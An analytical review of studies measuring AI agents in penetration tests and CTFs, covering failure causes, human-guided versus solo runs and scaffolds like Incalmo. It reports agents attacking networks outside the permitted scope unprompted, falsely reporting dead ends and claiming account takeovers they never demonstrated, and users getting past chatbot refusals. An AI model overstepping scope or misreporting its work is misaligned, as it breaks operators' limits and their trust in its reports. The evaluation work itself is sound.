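
### Why agents fail

*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. The reviewers conclude that agents can handle separate stages but often lose track of machines, accounts, passwords, sessions and routes when an attack moves from one stage to the next. When agents fail to move between machines inside a network, the reviewers usually blame the agents' outdated picture of that network. They note at least one exception, a research system called Incalmo.

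The review's 31% figure for whole attacks comes from PentestEval and applies to GPT-4o. PentestEval also reports low scores on separate stages, which is some evidence against the view that agents are good at them. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 can rely on models from 2024, as PentestEval does, so the review is more useful as a list of the ways agents fail than as a measure of how often current agents fail.

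Most of the failures in these studies have one of six causes, and only some of those are failures of chaining.

| Cause | What it would look like in the bookshop | Failure of chaining? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or stale state | The agent forgets the saved password, or keeps using it after the company has changed it | Yes |
| Taking plausible output for success | A page loads after a login attempt, and the agent wrongly concludes that it is inside the file server | Partly |
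| Staying too long on one path | The agent keeps searching the web server when the password would already open the file server | Yes |
| Failing to recover | A command fails, and the agent repeats it or gives up | Sometimes |
| Lacking a skill | The agent reaches the file server but has no idea how to obtain administrator rights | No |
| Running out of budget | The attempt ends while the agent is still making progress | Not in itself |

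Losing state is the clearest way an agent can fail to chain steps, because it can't use what it no longer knows. Extra memory did not help the stalled agents that Lovelace and colleagues examined, although better notes seem the obvious fix for lost state.

An agent can also remember everything it has found and still connect it badly. Yang and colleagues read the models' reasoning in PentestEval and found that the models judged each flaw separately and ignored which had to be exploited first. On one target, human experts saw that they needed to get into the application before they could run commands on it, but GPT-4o missed this.

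When an agent mistakes plausible output for success, the error begins within a single step. It becomes a chaining problem when later steps build on something the agent never achieved. The San Bernardino reviewers recommend that the model that carries out an action should not also judge whether it worked. A human expert could check instead, but so could a separate program.

Agents that stay on one path often do so because they follow a fixed routine. One of PentestEval's targets had a vulnerable page whose address appeared only in the website's source code. The simple staged program found the page early because it had to examine all the available evidence before attacking. PentestGPT found it only after much unrelated probing. PentestAgent never found it because its routine was built around common types of flaw.

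Recovery covers two abilities: repairing a faulty command, which is a skill within one step, and finding another route after a dead end, which is chaining. The models tested in PentestEval repaired commands fairly well when they could see the error message. Irregular found in late 2025 that models were good at writing commands and reading logs but struggled to decide what to test next, or how to change course when a path was blocked.

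RangeFactory is one of the few papers to measure how much a diagnosis helps. While the networks were being built, its attacking agent failed 77 attacks, seemingly because of how it carried them out. Given another 100 turns without advice, the agent completed 14 of them. It completed 31 when it also received a second agent's account of what had gone wrong, with the same number of extra turns. That advice came from an AI agent, not a human expert, but more than half of the attacks still failed with it.

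Better planning won't help an agent that lacks a necessary skill. Nearly half of the failed exploits in PentestEval left out settings that the attack required, and about a third changed special characters that it depended on. Models also misread ranges of version numbers written in symbols, although they understood the same ranges in words. An expert could correct many of these errors quickly, so expert guidance may raise an agent's score even when joining the steps isn't the problem. That would support the conclusion that agents have hidden capability, but weaken the usual explanation that they need help joining the steps.

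An agent that runs out of budget may have failed only because of the test's limit. GPT-5.5's only failures on AISI's longest tasks disappeared when the token limit was removed. But an agent can also use up its budget by forgetting a password and spending an hour on the wrong machine. Researchers will classify that failure as running out of budget if they record how the run ended, or as lost state if they look for the original mistake, so we can't simply add up the causes of failure from different studies.

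Jiang and colleagues also count an attack as failed when the agent refuses to continue or simply stops, so some failures have none of these causes. GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest score on RangeBench, but its median run lasted only 27 minutes and used 86 tool calls, well below the other models. It might have done better if it had kept going.

### Do stage tests flatter agents?

Tests of single stages usually start from a situation someone else has prepared. PentestEval gave each model the experts' answers from the previous stage instead of its own. A test of the fifth step in the bookshop would place the agent on the file server with the right account, a working connection and no earlier mistakes in its log. An agent that got there by itself might have none of these advantages.

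PentestEval suggests that agents do much better when they work from correct earlier results. GPT-4o completed 67% of attacks when it received correct answers for every stage before writing the exploit, and 31% when it had to use its own answers. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, the model also became more accurate when it restarted halfway from a correct value.

Stage tests can also understate how well agents carry out whole attacks. When Yang and colleagues tested exploit writing separately, GPT-4o's exploits worked only 27% of the time, but it completed 67% of whole attacks when given equally good information. This is probably because the separate test scored the first version of each exploit, whereas an agent carrying out a whole attack can revise its exploits and needs only one route to work.

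Tests of whole attacks may also skip a difficult part. AISI's cyber ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and most failed runs on RangeBench never got that far.

In RangeBench, agents don't get a clean start on the second and third machines, because they have to attack them from a foothold they gained themselves. Jiang and colleagues note that telling lost state from harder exploits would require comparing these agents with others that start at the second machine with a prepared foothold, but they did not run that comparison. If the agents with a prepared foothold did much better, an expert could help a lot by correcting an agent's understanding of the attack. If they did no better, the expert would have to help with the exploits.

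## What happened when testers with AI, testers without it and an agent alone attacked the same network?

Tests of agents working alone can show where attacks fail, but not how much working with a person would help. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, came close to measuring this in a trial with 40 penetration testers. They sorted the testers into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to AI. The assisted testers used Claude Code, a scaffold from Anthropic, with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network. An agent also attacked it once without human help.

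Outsiders could reach only one zone of the network, which held public websites and services. Three internal zones sat behind a firewall: an office network, an operations network and a core network. To reach them, an attacker had to take over something in the exposed zone and go through it. Testers received only the entry address and a list of the networks they were allowed to attack, about as much information as the least informed agents got in RangeBench.

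The testers then wrote up every weakness they had proved. Experts decided which findings were valid and gave more points for more severe ones.

### More findings, and more testers inside

| | 20 testers with AI | 20 testers without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
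| Reached an internal machine | 13 | 3 | No |

The AI helped the testers a lot. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the assisted tester had both a higher score and more findings. Findings rated high or critical account for 78% of the gap in mean scores. But a tester without AI got the highest score overall, 158, and the unassisted group made 16 findings that nobody in the assisted group made, 11 of them rated high or critical.

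All 40 testers gained a foothold in the exposed zone, so the groups differed mostly in how far they got from there. Thirteen assisted testers reached an internal machine, compared with three unassisted ones. If we ignore the pairing, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

Once inside, the groups did about equally well. Assisted testers who reached the internal zones made findings on an average of 7.8 machines or services, and unassisted ones on 8.0. So the assisted group's greater reach came from getting more people through the firewall. AI may still help after the first move inward, because the three testers who got inside without it may have been unusually good.

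These results measure how much the model helps testers. The argument for hidden capability depends on how much more the model achieves with a tester than alone, and the only run without a tester is the agent's single attempt.

### How much can one failed run show?

The agent scored 76 points without human help, more than the assisted testers' average and almost three times the unassisted average. It made 22 findings, including eight that none of the 40 testers made. Its findings were less serious on average, at about 3.5 points each compared with 4.3 for assisted testers.

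The agent never got past the exposed zone, however. It kept producing valid findings about one web application there, but they didn't get it any further into the network. For a company that wants a list of its weaknesses, this was a better result than a typical AI-assisted tester's, but it would not have given a thief the accounts database.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together make progress that is difficult for either alone. The trial provides good evidence that it is difficult for people alone, because 17 of 20 failed to get inside the network. The evidence about the agent alone comes from a single attempt.

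Seven of the 20 assisted testers also failed to get inside. An unaided agent with their 65% chance of success would fail in 35% of its runs, so a single failure is weak evidence that the agent can never get inside. That result is only about three times as likely from an agent that can never get inside as from one that succeeds 65% of the time. Three failures in a row would have been much stronger evidence, because an agent with a 65% chance would produce them only 4% of the time.

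The results are even compatible with testers and agents not helping each other at all. Suppose an assisted attack gets inside exactly when either the tester or the agent would have done so alone, and that the two succeed independently. The testers' own chance was 15%. If the agent's were 59%, meaning it failed about four runs in ten, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.41, or 65%, the same as the rate for assisted attacks in the trial.

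More runs of the agent alone would have been cheap. Each tester earned about $150, and the AI cost about 5% of what the assisted testers earned. At that price, twenty solo runs would have cost about as much as one more tester.

The choice of model also limits what the trial can show. DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash in September as the smallest model in a new family, and Vals AI (2026), a company that evaluates models, ranked it 15th of 56 on its general index. It is stronger at hacking than that rank suggests, scoring 74% on Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* against the leader's 80%.

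BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* is a more relevant benchmark here, with 100 private web targets. An agent works alone without hints, and a target counts as solved only if the agent completes four stages, from the first break to the end of the chain. V4.1-Flash solved 21 targets, one fewer than the leader. So the model can sometimes join steps by itself, and its failure in the trial doesn't show that it could never have reached the internal zones. But it failed to solve the other 79 targets, so it's plausible that it had a low chance of succeeding alone in the trial.

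Even a firm result for V4.1-Flash might not apply to stronger models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that some of these complete difficult cyber ranges without help.

### What the testers did

The trial gives better evidence about how people guide an agent. Every tester with AI began by giving the agent the whole job, with a goal and a permitted scope. Together they then intervened 1,131 times. The median was 44 interventions per tester, or one every 11 minutes over eight hours, but one tester intervened only 8 times and another 182 times.

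Yu and colleagues sorted the interventions by purpose and recorded whether the agent then continued the same line of attack, switched to another, or added a new one while keeping the old.

| Purpose | What the tester did | Number | Agent switched or added a line of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Chose a target, method, priority or next step | 544 | 45% |
| Constrain | Set a limit, or stopped something | 243 | 46% |
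| Inform | Supplied a fact or a result | 196 | 26% |
| Approve | Accepted what the agent proposed | 193 | 16% |
| Check | Asked for an explanation, a status report or proof | 146 | 18% |
| Correct | Pointed out an error | 40 | 20% |

The numbers add up to more than 1,131 because some interventions had several purposes.

Pointing out errors was by far the rarest kind of help the testers gave. Mostly they decided what the agent should work on, so they are poorly described by the compounding formula, which assumes a helper who waits for a step to fail and then repairs it. The two roles overlap somewhat, because a tester who sends a stalled agent to a new target is rescuing a failed attempt without correcting a mistake.

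Testers intervened most often when the agent already had a foothold and was trying to extend the attack, which is where people should matter if the argument for steering is right. Eighteen testers made 346 interventions at this stage. Another 232 interventions came while the agent was gathering information, and 209 while it was organising and reporting results.

Overall, the agent continued the same line of attack after 65% of interventions, switched to another after 31% and added a new one after 4%. An intervention could still help when the agent stayed on the same line. In one clear case of chaining, a tester told the agent to use the machine it had just taken over to explore the internal networks, and the agent found internal machines and services it could reach. A change of direction can equally be a mistake, and the trial did not measure how often changing direction helped.

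More than half of the interventions (614) happened because the agent had stopped to wait for a reply. In about a quarter of these, the tester approved something the agent had proposed. One approval led to a breakthrough. The agent suggested testing a route to the internal networks, the tester agreed, and the route worked. An agent instructed to carry on without asking would not have needed that approval.

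Testers who intervened more also scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). This correlation could arise even if steering didn't help, because an attack that is going well produces more discoveries to respond to, and a skilled or keen tester may both intervene more and do better for other reasons.

Scores varied widely even between two testers who each used about 500 million tokens. One intervened 83 times and scored 135, the highest score with AI. The other intervened 14 times and scored 12, slightly below the median for testers without AI. A third tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but used about three times as many tokens. It looks as if letting an agent try more can substitute for correcting it, though three people are too few to estimate how many extra tokens would replace one intervention.

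Some of the testers' help affected the score but not the attack. After long runs, agents left earlier results out of their reports, and two testers recovered several findings by asking the agent to look through its records again. Agents also credited results to the wrong machine or described an account takeover they had never demonstrated. Experts rejected a quarter of the findings that assisted testers submitted, compared with about a fifth of those from unassisted testers. A person who catches such errors is useful to a client but less useful to an intruder, who doesn't have to write a report.

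### Accepting or rejecting a dead end

The clearest contrast in Yu and colleagues' trial is between testers A12 and A13, whose agents both reported that they had run out of options.

A12's agent concluded that it had exhausted the attacks it was trying without gaining control of the target. A12 told it to investigate further, and later to explore more broadly. The agent then gained another foothold and reached the internal machines. A13's agent already had a foothold but couldn't get deeper into the network, and it concluded that no workable attacks remained. A13 accepted this and stopped testing.

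The agent was wrong to report a dead end in A12's case. It was probably wrong in A13's as well, since 13 other testers found a way in with the same model, although none of them was continuing from A13's exact position. An agent that falsely reports a dead end has misjudged the state of the attack, and its report can end an attempt that still has hours left.

A12 only had to tell the agent to keep looking, and didn't need to know where the opening was. A beginner could have given the same instruction, or a program could have kept the agent from stopping early. But a beginner may have no reason to disbelieve the agent, while an experienced tester knows that a network of this kind usually has another way in.

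Other interventions depended more clearly on skill. One tester could tell from experience that an attack was taking too long and asked the agent to find out why. The agent diagnosed the problem, changed its approach and gained full control of an internal Windows machine. Another tester saw that the agent had stalled on a web application and sent it back to a different one, GoFinance, and from there it reached the internal network. The unaided agent never moved on from the application where this one had stalled.

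Suggesting GoFinance to the unaided agent would have been good advice, since 12 of the 13 assisted testers who reached an internal machine got in that way. But agents can find this route without a person suggesting it. One tester directed the agent to attack the network's gateway, which two unassisted testers had used to get inside. The agent failed there, changed approach and got in through GoFinance.

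The gateway attempt also shows a limit of steering. The tester chose a route that worked for people, but the agent couldn't carry out the attack. No other assisted tester had the agent try that route, and none of the assisted testers got inside through the gateway. In *Autonomous Adversary*, agents with an expert's plan also had trouble executing its steps.

These cases show how a person can make a difference, but Yu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and nobody reran the attack from the same point without the person's help. A12's agent might have found the second foothold if it had started again.

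### How expert were the testers?

The argument is about experts, but the 40 testers varied in experience, which Yu and colleagues rated from CVs and records of past projects. Each group had three people with extensive real-world experience, ten who had worked independently for a sustained period, six with established hands-on experience and one who had only worked on practical projects.

The trial's results are not broken down by experience. Thirteen of the assisted testers were in the top two experience categories and 13 got into the network, but the results don't show whether these were the same people. We therefore can't tell whether the agent helped the most experienced testers more, or helped the less experienced more because they had more room to improve. With only three highly experienced people in each group, a breakdown would have been weak evidence anyway.

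The trial casts doubt on the idea that people join the steps of an attack while the model supplies the technical skill. Most of the testers had sustained independent experience, and all of them gained a foothold, yet without AI only three could turn it into access to the internal network within eight hours. Some may have known what to do next but lacked the time to do it. An agent that quickly handles the technical work gives a person more time to pursue several routes, so it can help join the steps even if it is no better at planning.

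### Attacks outside the permitted area

Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers attacked something outside the permitted scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 unassisted ones. The assisted group made 505 such attempts and the unassisted group 8. Four assisted testers made most of these attempts, between 85 and 133 each, but the difference remains when they are excluded.

The agents often caused the out-of-scope testing themselves. In one run, the tester asked the agent to check two permitted networks, and it found a third and began testing that one without being told to. In another, the agent offered an out-of-scope network as one of several options and the tester picked it. The agent later recognised that the network was not on the original list, but carried on because the tester had approved it. A12's agent refused at one point to go out of scope, but went out of scope later in the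 same run.

The unaided agent made 73 out-of-scope attempts, and 16 of the 20 assisted testers made fewer. This suggests that people usually restrained the agent, but a single unaided run is a weak baseline, both for this comparison and for the one about getting into the network.

Counting all 1,131 interventions as help that an attacker needs would exaggerate how much human work an intrusion requires, because some of them made the agent safer rather than more effective. Almost 30% of the interventions made while extending an attack set limits on the agent or stopped it. Some of these saved time, as when a tester halted a slow attempt to guess passwords, but others kept the agent within the rules, which a criminal would have no reason to do.

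### What practitioners report

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people who do penetration testing, with a median of three years' experience. In the previous year, 159 of them had used AI tools for it. Of these users, 87% said they still had to intervene, mostly at key decisions. Sixty users mainly give the agent a goal and limits and let it plan and carry out the attack, and 46 of these 60 said they still had to step in.

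This fits the trial, where every tester delegated the whole job and then kept intervening. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would do without intervention, because people who always step in seldom see that.

Practitioners saw limits to AI's abilities at several stages of an attack, not only in chaining. Asked about extending an attack from a foothold, 38% thought AI could do it alone or with limited checking, compared with 44% for finding weaknesses and choosing a direction, and 37% for verifying results. Asked to name up to two problems they met most often, 40% of users chose handling complex environments and state, the option closest to a failure of chaining, while 37% chose misunderstanding the environment or the direction of attack and 31% chose unreliable exploits.

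The problems users report seem to depend on how they divide the work with an agent. Of those who hand over one task at a time and decide the next step themselves, 59% named trouble with complex environments and state, compared with 25% of those who hand over the whole attack. Perhaps information gets lost at each handover between person and agent, in which case a human who joins the steps creates some of the problem. Or people may delegate whole attacks only when they have better agents or easier targets. Under full delegation, out-of-scope or unsafe actions were the more common complaint, at 43%.

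The survey also asked whether people should stay involved if AI could do all the technical work, and 85% said yes. Their main reason was control of risks and limits, which 66% chose, followed by checking results, at 54%. Only 41% chose attack decisions and understanding the environment. So a professional can consider a human essential without believing that one would help the agent get much further. Nearly all responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, and practitioners elsewhere use different tools under different rules.

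## Does human guidance help as much in other tests?

The agent that Yu and colleagues ran without a human guide never reached an internal machine, but it had only one attempt. Other researchers have tested agents with and without help on sets of tasks, and their results varied widely. In one test, a guide tripled the number of tasks an agent solved. In another, people raised the number of solved challenges from twelve to fourteen. In a third, an agent solved everything with almost no guidance. Much of the difference comes from what the helpers knew, how capable the model was and how people used the AI.

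### A guide who tripled the score

The largest gain from human guidance came in an early test. In *AUTOPENBENCH*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) built 33 vulnerable targets and had GPT-4o attack them both alone and with a person guiding it. Of these targets, 22 cover the basics of a security course and 11 use real, publicly documented flaws. The attacks are short, with efficient solutions taking 3 to 19 commands.

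| Type of task | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Web security | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Network security | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Real flaws | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 33 | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

The unaided agent received the whole task at once, while the guided agent received one sub-task at a time. The guided agent worked alone on each sub-task until it judged that it had finished or ran out of steps, and then wrote a report. The person read the report and wrote the next sub-task.

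Gioacchini and colleagues give an example of such a series. The person told the agent to find the target, get in as a particular user and look for a badly configured setting, then told it to keep looking. The person later pointed out that the agent did not yet have administrator rights and told it to correct its mistake. The person supplied the plan and checked the results, but left the commands to the agent.

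Whether the guide knew the solutions matters a great deal, because an expert attacking an unfamiliar network would not know them. In describing the guided agent, Gioacchini and colleagues call the helper a user and mention neither their experience nor what they knew. The example names the account to break into and the kind of weakness to look for, which someone who had built the task would know. But if the guide had known every answer and been free to give it, the agent should have managed more than 64%. On one task, the guided agent kept attacking the wrong kind of database query, and on another it kept trying a type of attack that didn't fit the flaw. One sentence from an informed guide might have corrected either mistake. Perhaps the guide didn't know the answer or held it back, or perhaps the agent couldn't act on the advice.

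The two agents also differed in how their memory was handled. After each sub-task, the software cleared the guided agent's memory and left it only its own report. Gioacchini and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to this and to the smaller tasks. They did not test an agent that wrote its own sub-tasks and cleared its memory between them, so we don't know how much of the gain required a person.

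On the real flaws, guidance helped most in finding the weakness. The unaided agent always found the target machine but identified the vulnerable program only 55% of the time, because it tended to rely on a first scan instead of looking more closely. The guided agent found the right program and a suitable exploit in all 11 tasks and completed eight of them.

Guidance helped much less where the model lacked a skill. The guided agent solved only one of the four cryptography tasks, and it had almost solved that one alone, recovering all but the last two characters of the hidden string. It failed the other three with and without guidance.

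Cybench's prepared questions, which were also meant to lead an agent to the solution, raised GPT-4o's score by only five percentage points. The tasks were different and mostly harder, but the help also differed. Zhang and colleagues wrote the questions in advance, so they could not tell an agent that its last step had failed, whereas AutoPenBench's guide could.

Later agents have achieved part of the same improvement without human guidance. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists results from several papers, including one in which an agent called TermiAgent solved 15 of the 33 tasks within five attempts. That is slightly more than halfway from the unaided score to the guided one. The comparison is rough because the papers used different models, budgets and degrees of autonomy.

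### Two more challenges out of five

Guidance added much less to a stronger agent. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour CTF at a university with 17 new challenges, whose solutions no model could have seen in training. Agents working alone also had up to three attempts at each challenge. The best, a commercial security agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges for less than $100. Its 4,900 points would have put it second among the human teams.

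The agent's developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed, using a mode that let them watch its work and step in. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 points and put it in first place.

The guide in AutoPenBench tripled the agent's score, while the developers raised their agent's score by a sixth. But the guide had 26 failures to work on and the developers had five. The guide turned 14 of the 26 into successes (54%), and the developers did so for two of the five (40%). Five challenges are too few to show that the developers were less effective. The gains differed mainly because the newer agent had fewer failures to fix, as we would expect from the compounding formula.

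Tang and colleagues describe one of the two rescues in detail. The agent had to find the password for a graphical program, but the test computer had no display, and the agent used up its budget trying to make the program run. A person experienced in reverse engineering told the agent to study the code instead, and later suggested that it look at more of the code. There it found the part it had missed.

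A few remarks from a skilled person redirected an agent that could do the rest, which is the kind of help people who argue for steering have in mind. The person also supplied a file that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading. Supplying it took no expertise and would have been unnecessary if the test computer had been better prepared.

The developers knew their own agent unusually well, and they chose when to step in. The agent also got another attempt at each challenge with their help, but nobody tested how it would do on another attempt without help. Extra turns alone let RangeFactory's agent complete some of the attacks it had failed, so part of the improvement seen with the developers' help might have come from trying again.

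### People who passed on commands

The students in the competition used AI quite differently. Tang and colleagues studied 41 of the 95 competitors, who could use a chat assistant with the same Claude models as the agents. Most were undergraduates, 17 had never entered a CTF, and only three rated themselves experts in the subjects the challenges covered.

Before the competition, most players said they preferred to understand commands before running them. In practice, they usually ran what the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its commands after reviewing them. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the conversations and thought these players were relaying text between the AI and the computer without judging the steps for themselves, which a scaffold can do faster.

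Most human teams scored lower than the best agent alone, although they had access to the same models. So adding a person does not always raise a model's score. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent had better software than the chat assistant and the players did not use AI for everything.

Tang and colleagues also asked how many security challenges each player had previously solved with AI, and used the answer as a measure of skill with AI. Players who rated highly on both this and knowledge of security generally scored best. The other groups differed sharply:

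| Knowledge of security | Skill with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 64% had medium or high scores |
| Low | Low | 85% solved at most one challenge |
| Medium or high | Low | 2 of 3 people solved at most one challenge |

Skill with AI seems able to make up for limited knowledge of security, but not the other way round. The evidence is thin, however. Only three people knew security fairly well but had little experience with AI. The percentages also imply that at least 24 players had little knowledge of security, while the players' own ratings put the number at 22. And anyone who has solved many security challenges with AI has practiced solving security challenges as well as using AI.

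In the conversations, the stronger players told the assistant what they suspected and gave it error messages and results that it could not otherwise see. Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for the others. Some of the weakest players repeatedly submitted the same challenge in a single conversation without adding new information, which worked only 13% of the time.

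An agent with direct access to the computer can read the error messages itself, so some of these players' help mattered only because they were working through a chat window. A knowledgeable player's suspicions are closer to real guidance. But the study included only three experts, so the competition can't show how much an expert's suspicions help.

### Being told where to look

Sometimes the human only supplies a target. In late 2025, Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident. An experienced penetration tester had already solved all ten. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, compares agents given one website with agents told to search the whole domain that hosted all ten.

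| | One named website | The whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved | 9 of 10 | Fewer than 9, but often several in one run |
| Cost per success | Under $1 for six challenges, $1 to $10 for three | 2 to 2.5 times as much, but still $1 to $10 |

When the agents had no particular target, they jumped from site to site, ran superficial tests and seldom followed up what they found, while the human tester concentrated on whatever looked promising. The agents performed worse here because they had to decide what to investigate further, a part of chaining attack steps that experts do well.

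However, naming the website told the agent that this site had a flaw worth finding, which an expert would not know at the start of a real attack. The agents also didn't need an expert to do better, because a simple program could send an agent to every site in turn. At about $2 a run, ten sites would cost $20. Repeated runs were already part of the method, because the agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs on three of the nine solved challenges. At a company with thousands of addresses, most of them without serious flaws, the cost would rise and an expert's sense of where to look would help more.

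All three models failed the same challenge. Solving it required finding passwords left in public code repositories, but the agents kept attacking the website. An expert could have told them to look elsewhere, though Wiz Research and Irregular did not test whether that would have been enough.

They also describe a real investigation in which human input seems to have made an agent perform worse. A monitoring system had detected suspicious use of a customer's server, and the investigators wanted to know how the intruder had got in. They gave an agent three directories from an initial search. The agent spent an hour and about 500 actions on them and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a wider search and found the opening, an exposed administration page, in about five minutes.

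The comparison behind Wiz and Irregular's conclusion that "AI iterates; humans pivot" was uneven. The human investigator had watched the agent fail before starting, and searched with a list of possible addresses almost six times as long as the one used to produce the agent's starting information. Nobody gave the agent the longer list. Wiz and Irregular suggest that giving an agent partial results can lead it to limit its search to them. If so, the investigator first helped by undoing the effect of the instructions that people had given the agent.

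### Teams that chose to use AI

Much larger competitions have compared people who use AI with people who don't. The training company Hack The Box ran one called NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges and a 72-hour limit. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers 120 teams that used agents under human supervision and 958 teams without AI. No group of agents worked alone, so the results concern only what AI adds to people.

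| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, as a multiple of the rate without |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

The figure of 3.2 is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Hack The Box averaged the ratios for individual challenges, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human-only team solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 40% and 0.2% of the time. The ratios are 1.25 and 10, which average 5.6, yet the AI teams solve only about 30% more challenges. Another reason is that more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

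The strongest teams gained mainly in speed. In the top 5%, AI teams were about four times as fast, based on the median time to solve each challenge. The results for ordinary teams conflict. Hack The Box's report gives a 43% speed advantage across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as slightly slower on average. Both could be correct if a few AI teams were very slow, which would raise the average time but barely affect the median. SecurityBrief US describes sizeable productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less skilled ones.

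A human-only team solved all 36 challenges that weekend, while the best team with a supervised AI agent solved 32. But there were eight times as many human-only teams, so we would expect the best of them to be exceptional.

Above all, the teams chose whether to compete with AI. People who had an agent ready to enter may have been more skilled or motivated than the average human-only team, which would explain some of the AI teams' advantage. Many of the best hackers may also have preferred to compete without AI, which would make its advantage look too small among the top teams.

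The same problem affects Hack The Box's 2026 competition for company security teams, where 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent account, though agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all solutions. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this association does not prove that agents improved the results, but still concludes that AI is most valuable when people who already understand the problem direct it. That may be true, but neither competition tested it by running the same agents without those people.

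### The same tasks, a few months later

The research organisation RAND avoided self-selection by randomly assigning people to use AI or not in a trial it ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The 157 participants were novices and people with technical skills, but not expert attackers. Half could use AI models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots. Participants had eight hours to work through challenges that formed three complete attack chains.

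The AI made little measurable difference. Most of the gains in completed attacks were small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. It helped novices most with the first questions, which suggests that it was more useful for starting an attack than for finishing one. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three more messages to get past a refusal.

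The participants included people with some background in security, and they used models that contained a lot of information about hacking, but they could not complete the harder attacks. A reader in January 2026 could reasonably have concluded from these results that they needed an expert.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for a total of less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people did little more than handle unresponsive processes.

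This is strong evidence that tasks of this length do not require an expert. The agent chose and connected the steps by itself, even on the harder challenges, which technical people with a chatbot and eight hours had failed. If joining the steps required an expert's planning, the agent should have failed those challenges too. An expert could not have raised its completion rate, because it completed every challenge. At most, an expert might have made the attacks slightly faster.

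RAND's retest used newer models than the trial and let them run commands and respond to the results without waiting for a person to pass messages back and forth. Neither change added help from an expert. Sperisen and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, but the competition that Tang and colleagues studied suggests that both matter. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that competition solved between 3 and 12 challenges, depending on the scaffold, and the best scaffold solved only 3 when it ran the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.

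The trial's original finding still describes how 2025 chatbots affected the people who took part. It doesn't show that the models needed a human to join the steps of an attack, or that later agents would. Aguirre and colleagues measured how much AI helps lower-skilled people, whose difficulty in using a chatbot can hide what a model could do with direct access to a computer.

The retest also has limits. In at least one case, a model saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target. Nobody was watching for the attacks or responding to them, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders. An expert might still have more to do in longer attacks, although Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models have now beaten AISI's most difficult cyber range as well.

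## Can software do the joining instead of an expert?

In RAND's retest, newer models in a ready-made scaffold completed every challenge without an expert. But people designed that scaffold, and good design may supply some of what an expert would otherwise add during an attack. If so, the expertise has to be provided only once, and anyone with the software can reuse it. Researchers have tested this by changing the software around a model but not the model itself.

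### How Incalmo divides the work

In most scaffolds, the model decides what to do and also writes each command. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, separated the two jobs. Their system, built at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, has three parts:

- **A planner.** This is a language model that chooses among five actions: scan a network, search a machine for useful information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, or copy data out.
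- **Components that carry out the actions.** These are ordinary programs, not language models. To move to another machine, for instance, a component looks up the machine's known flaws and picks a matching attack from a library.
- **Services that keep track of the attack.** One stores every machine, flaw and password found so far, so the model can look up a fact when it needs it. Another works out possible routes through the network and can recommend the next step. A third maintains connections to the machines already under control.

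In the bookshop example, the model would output an instruction to search the web server. A component would find and record the saved password, and the model would then only have to output an instruction to move to the file server.

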